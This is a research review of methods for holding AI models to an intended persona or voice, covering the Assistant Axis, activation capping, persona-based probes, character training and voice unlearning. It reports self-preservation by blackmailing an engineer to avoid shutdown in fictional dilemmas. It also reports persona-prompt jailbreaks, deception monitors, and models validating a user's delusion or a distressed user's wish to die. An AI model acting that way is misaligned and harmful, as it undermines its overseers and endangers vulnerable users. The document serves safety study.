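A developer who wants a model to keep to one character or one voice can intervene in four places:

| Where the control acts | What it can reach | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A persona set by instructions or examples; a voice or face, if the developer chooses the reference | Users can counter it, and its effect can fade |
| Activations | Traits with a known direction inside the model | Needs access to the model's internals; strong changes can garble the output |
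| Weights | The default persona, or the ability to copy a particular voice | Further training, which can affect other abilities |
| Output | Any trait that a classifier can recognise | Interrupts or blocks answers and leaves the model unchanged |

Controls on the input take the least effort. Safety-first instructions reduced the harm from harmful examples, and a short corrective exchange restored the assistant's manner in coding sessions. But the benefit may not last. When Ding and colleagues tested answer formats, Claude Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time without the exchange, 95% right after it, and 85% up to 100 replies later.

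### The Assistant Axis

To correct a persona through the activations, a developer first needs a measure of how far the model has moved. Christina Lu and colleagues proposed one in *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and applied persona-vector extraction on a large scale:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as reviewer, jester and ghost, and had Claude write five system prompts for each.
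2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't express it enough.
3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the vector for the default persona:

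*v* = *h*(default) − average *h*(role)

The last step used only answers fully in character, in which the model never mentioned being an AI.

Any two groups of answers would differ somewhat, so the researchers also looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most, without using the default persona. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default persona lay almost at the consultant end. At the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble the assistant.

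Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model even when a prompt called it an economist, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when steered away from the assistant. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that assign a persona to get harmful answers. Without steering, those prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a persona got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

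The models moved away from the assistant persona in simulated conversations about therapy and philosophy. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

The model's position tended to move away from the assistant persona when users demanded that it reflect on its own workings, asked what it experiences, expressed personal distress, or requested a distinctive authorial voice. Practical questions and requests for technical explanations or editing kept it near that persona. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who dealt in inside tips. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to its usual range and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had answered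 the earlier unethical requests every time.

A model's distance from the assistant persona is only a rough guide to how often it will give harmful answers. When the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the model's position on the axis correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, so an alarm based on the axis alone would go off for both, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

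### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that need no correction. Activation capping sets a floor instead. With *v* scaled to a length of 1, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *h* · *v* is the model's position on the axis and τ is the floor. Suppose that τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and raises the position to exactly 5. The rest of the activation, at right angles to *v*, stays the same.

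The researchers applied the rule to every token and found that it had to act on several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of positions in the data from their role experiments, which was close to the default persona's average. A floor that close to the average presumably also alters many activations in a model that has not drifted.

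These settings reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based prompts by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's own summary of the research. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it.

This is a large effect for a change that needs no training, but the protection is far from complete. The prompts had produced harmful answers at least 65% of the time, so after a 60% reduction they would still do so at least a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by trying many combinations on these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse. None of the benchmarks measured creative writing or role-play, where a pull towards the assistant would probably do the most damage.

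Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was trying to misuse the model. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened an AI's consciousness, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user said relatives were worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed both conversations with capping, Qwen answered the user's claims more cautiously, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in each replay, so these tests can't show how a real person would have responded to the changed replies.

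A floor can also protect the quality of the text. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar floor with a different direction, one associated with coherent English. When a steered activation moves too far from that direction, the method pulls it back.

### Whether one axis is enough

Ding and colleagues used this axis when they tried and failed to steer Qwen 3 32B back to the assistant's manner. The activations moved back towards the assistant, but the score for assistant-like manner fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. They added a vector at one middle layer, whereas capping sets a floor across eight later ones, so their experiment did not test capping. Their score is also narrower, measuring mainly whether the model disclaims personal preferences. Still, the result shows that restoring a model's position on the axis does not necessarily restore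 its behaviour.

Placing the assistant at one end of a scale and characters at the other may also be too simple. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B as the assistant, as four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of stories. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and every persona. Features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories, apart from one in an early layer. An assigned persona therefore seems to keep much of the assistant and add to it, while a character in a story does not.

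Danilov and colleagues found two features that help separate the assistant from an immersed character. Suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant describing a character, while strengthening them made the prose more literary. One of the features was active in 4% of the assistant's ordinary samples, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress and 16% of those where the user expressed anger. In some of these replies, the assistant added stage directions or adopted a theatrical tone. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about distressed users and suggests a more specific target for a control than the whole axis. However, Danilov and colleagues selected these features in a small model, and they used their own axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant.

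A single axis may be a particularly poor fit for a model whose developer wants a richer default persona. In the models Lu and colleagues tested, the assistant's end of the axis goes with traits such as being grounded and transparent, and the other end with being dramatic or enigmatic. If a developer wanted an assistant with a dramatic streak, a floor on this axis could suppress that streak along with the unwanted characters. Recomputing the axis from the new default persona might help, but the result would still be a single direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear direction probably misses parts of the assistant, and that they tested no frontier, reasoning or mixture-of-experts models (the last use only part of their weights for each token).

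The obvious alternative is to control several traits at once, with a vector for each. But the vectors interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the directions for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and of 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. For two vectors *a* and *b* of length 1,

(*a* + *b*) · *a* = 1 + cos(*a*, *b*)

so adding "concise" and "expert" together leaves each with only 0.55 of its intended strength, while "casual" and "empathetic" each get 1.46. Steering with separate vectors at different layers avoids adding them up directly, but *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that it can make the text still less coherent.

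Controlling even a narrow trait may take more than one direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing one direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made it give in to user pressure about a quarter less often. Where researchers measure a direction also matters. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a direction that runs from individual to institutional roles. In a Qwen model, the version measured at the end of the role prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the version averaged over the answers, so a control built from one could miss much of the other.

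### Monitors built from personas

A developer can also use persona directions just to detect a problem, and let another system or a person handle it. The usual detector is a linear probe trained on examples of the bad behaviour, but such a probe often fails on new kinds of text because it has learned quirks of its training set.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to remove those quirks before training the probe. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the averages varied most. For each new answer, the probe then received only its positions along these three directions, instead of the thousands of numbers in the full activation. They did the same for sycophancy,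 with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

The researchers trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others that covered the same behaviour. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probe worked better than the probe trained on the full activations, and it improved most where the full-activation probe had transferred poorly. It sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. That trade-off is reasonable for a monitor, since a developer can't know in advance what form deception will take.

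The first direction was also somewhat useful as a detector without further training, and a set of directions built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together improved transfer between the two behaviours. But the sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes trained on one did poorly on the other, so even sycophancy may not be a single behaviour. The tests covered only two small Llama models, and some test sets had fewer than 50 examples. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to decide when to run a classifier that needs more, because a probe alone raises too many false alarms.

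### Training a firmer default persona

Capping and monitoring have to run every time someone uses the model. Training can instead make the intended persona harder to displace. Companies such as Anthropic already train their models' characters but have not published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, this method had a deeper effect than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers first write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one about using humour even with serious subjects. A larger model then writes answers in character, and the model being trained learns to prefer them to its own. Finally, the model trains on 12,000 texts in which it describes itself or talks to a copy of itself, adding details that the constitution left out.

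The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 11 personas, including humorous, poetic and loving ones. To test how firmly the personas held, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, then had a classifier guess the persona from the answer. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to the generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training worked best on average.

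Another of their tests used a contrary example. The researchers put a reply from the original, untrained model into the conversation and then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". If a model copies its earlier replies, this should pull it back to its old manner. These are the classifier's F1 scores for recognising the trained persona in the second reply:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
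|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The third stage made the persona much more resistant to an example of different behaviour. But the test used only one contrary reply, while the assigned characters described earlier faded over up to a hundred rounds.

Maiya and colleagues report that the training has little or no effect on general ability unless the persona requires it. Their results broadly support this, with one exception. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. A judge model found the trained answers more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, but the same model had written the example answers for the second stage. The method also works for harmful characters. One of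 the 11 personas gave subtly harmful advice, so the safety of a firm persona depends on its constitution.

A developer also needs the character to hold in situations that training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it took the harmful option:

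| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on good behaviour alone worked poorly, even when the situations were much like the test. Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas, although in the advice data the user faced the problem and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader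 set of safety tests.

Another result suggests that training had tied good behaviour partly to one character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although it still often misbehaved as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model then fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs act. If so, a user who gives the model a new name and role could unintentionally weaken its safety training. The researchers therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before training it on chats. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

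Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training ended up with different values, depending on which description of the intended character they had been trained on first. Examples of good behaviour fit many possible characters, and the documents seem to help determine which one the model learns.

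These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from older models and from tests of harmful actions, not from long conversations in which a persona might fade. Such tests can also overstate progress. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

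### Keeping a model out of other people's voices

A speaking model can also stop using its assigned voice. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report, describes rare cases in which the model began imitating the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it suddenly shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. The user's speech is part of the model's input, so it can presumably act as an unintended example.

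OpenAI trained the model to answer only in preset voices, which it had made with voice actors. It also ran a separate classifier on the audio during the conversation, and the system stopped the output if the voice did not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. But the model can still imitate other voices, so the protection depends on the classifier. A company can enforce such a check on its own service, but anyone who runs an open model such as VoxCPM2 can leave it out.

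In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to copy a person's voice, but only for people who ask. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data and retraining the model doesn't work, because a cloning model can copy voices it was not trained on. The researchers therefore trained the model to respond differently to certain voices.

They used VoiceBox, a system from Meta that fills in missing stretches of speech from a text and the surrounding audio. If it receives only the text, it speaks in a random voice. For each person who had opted out, the researchers gave the model a recording of that person and trained it to produce what the original model would have said without one. For everyone else, they continued the ordinary training:

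total loss = 0.2 × loss on other speakers + 0.8 × loss on opted-out speakers

The target voice has to be random because a fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch, would be easy to reverse. These are the results for ten opted-out speakers, including the output's similarity to the reference recording:

| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity, opted out | Similarity, others | Words wrong, opted out | Words wrong, others |
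|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Trained to differ from the original on their voices | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Trained towards random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

A similarity of 0.169 is about what the researchers measured between recordings of different people. Training the model only to differ from the original hid the voices almost as well but ruined the speech, probably because the model represents voice and words together. Training towards random voices reduced other speakers' similarity by only 2.8% and raised their word error rate by 0.4 percentage points. Listeners rated the likeness to the opted-out voices at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. The method also worked for a speaker who was not in the original training data.

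However, the method needed an average of about 15 minutes of recordings for each of the ten people, so someone who wants protection may first have to give the provider a sizable sample of their voice. The experiments covered at most ten people at a time, while a public service could receive thousands of requests. The average loss was small, but it could be larger for people who sound like someone who has opted out. Kim and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it.

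### Faces, and imitation with permission

Developers of image models face a similar choice between blocking likenesses and restricting how people use them. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. In March 2025, it adopted narrower rules, described in its safety document for image generation in GPT-4o. The model could draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Filters aimed to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, along with categories such as erotic or violent content.

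An opt-out list works best when the user types a famous name. It offers little protection to a private person whose photograph somebody else uploads, because the system would have to recognise the face and check whether that person had agreed. Controls on how a photograph is used, such as a ban on sexual images, don't require identifying the person, but they leave the likeness available for every other use.

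Strict controls interfere with legitimate imitation. A dubbing studio may want an actor's own voice in another language, and someone with motor neurone disease may want to keep speaking in their original voice. A service limited to preset voices can't do either. Unlearning could harm the person it protects, since someone who opts out and later loses their voice would need a different model, or an older copy of the original, to restore it.

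The conflict is milder for role-play, because a model can adopt a character's manner without its harmful behaviour. With activation capping, Qwen still agreed to play the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Separating legitimate from harmful use is harder for a voice, because a patient needs the same likeness that a fraudster would use. The provider would have to check who is asking and whether the speaker has agreed, and it cannot determine these from the recording or the model's activations.
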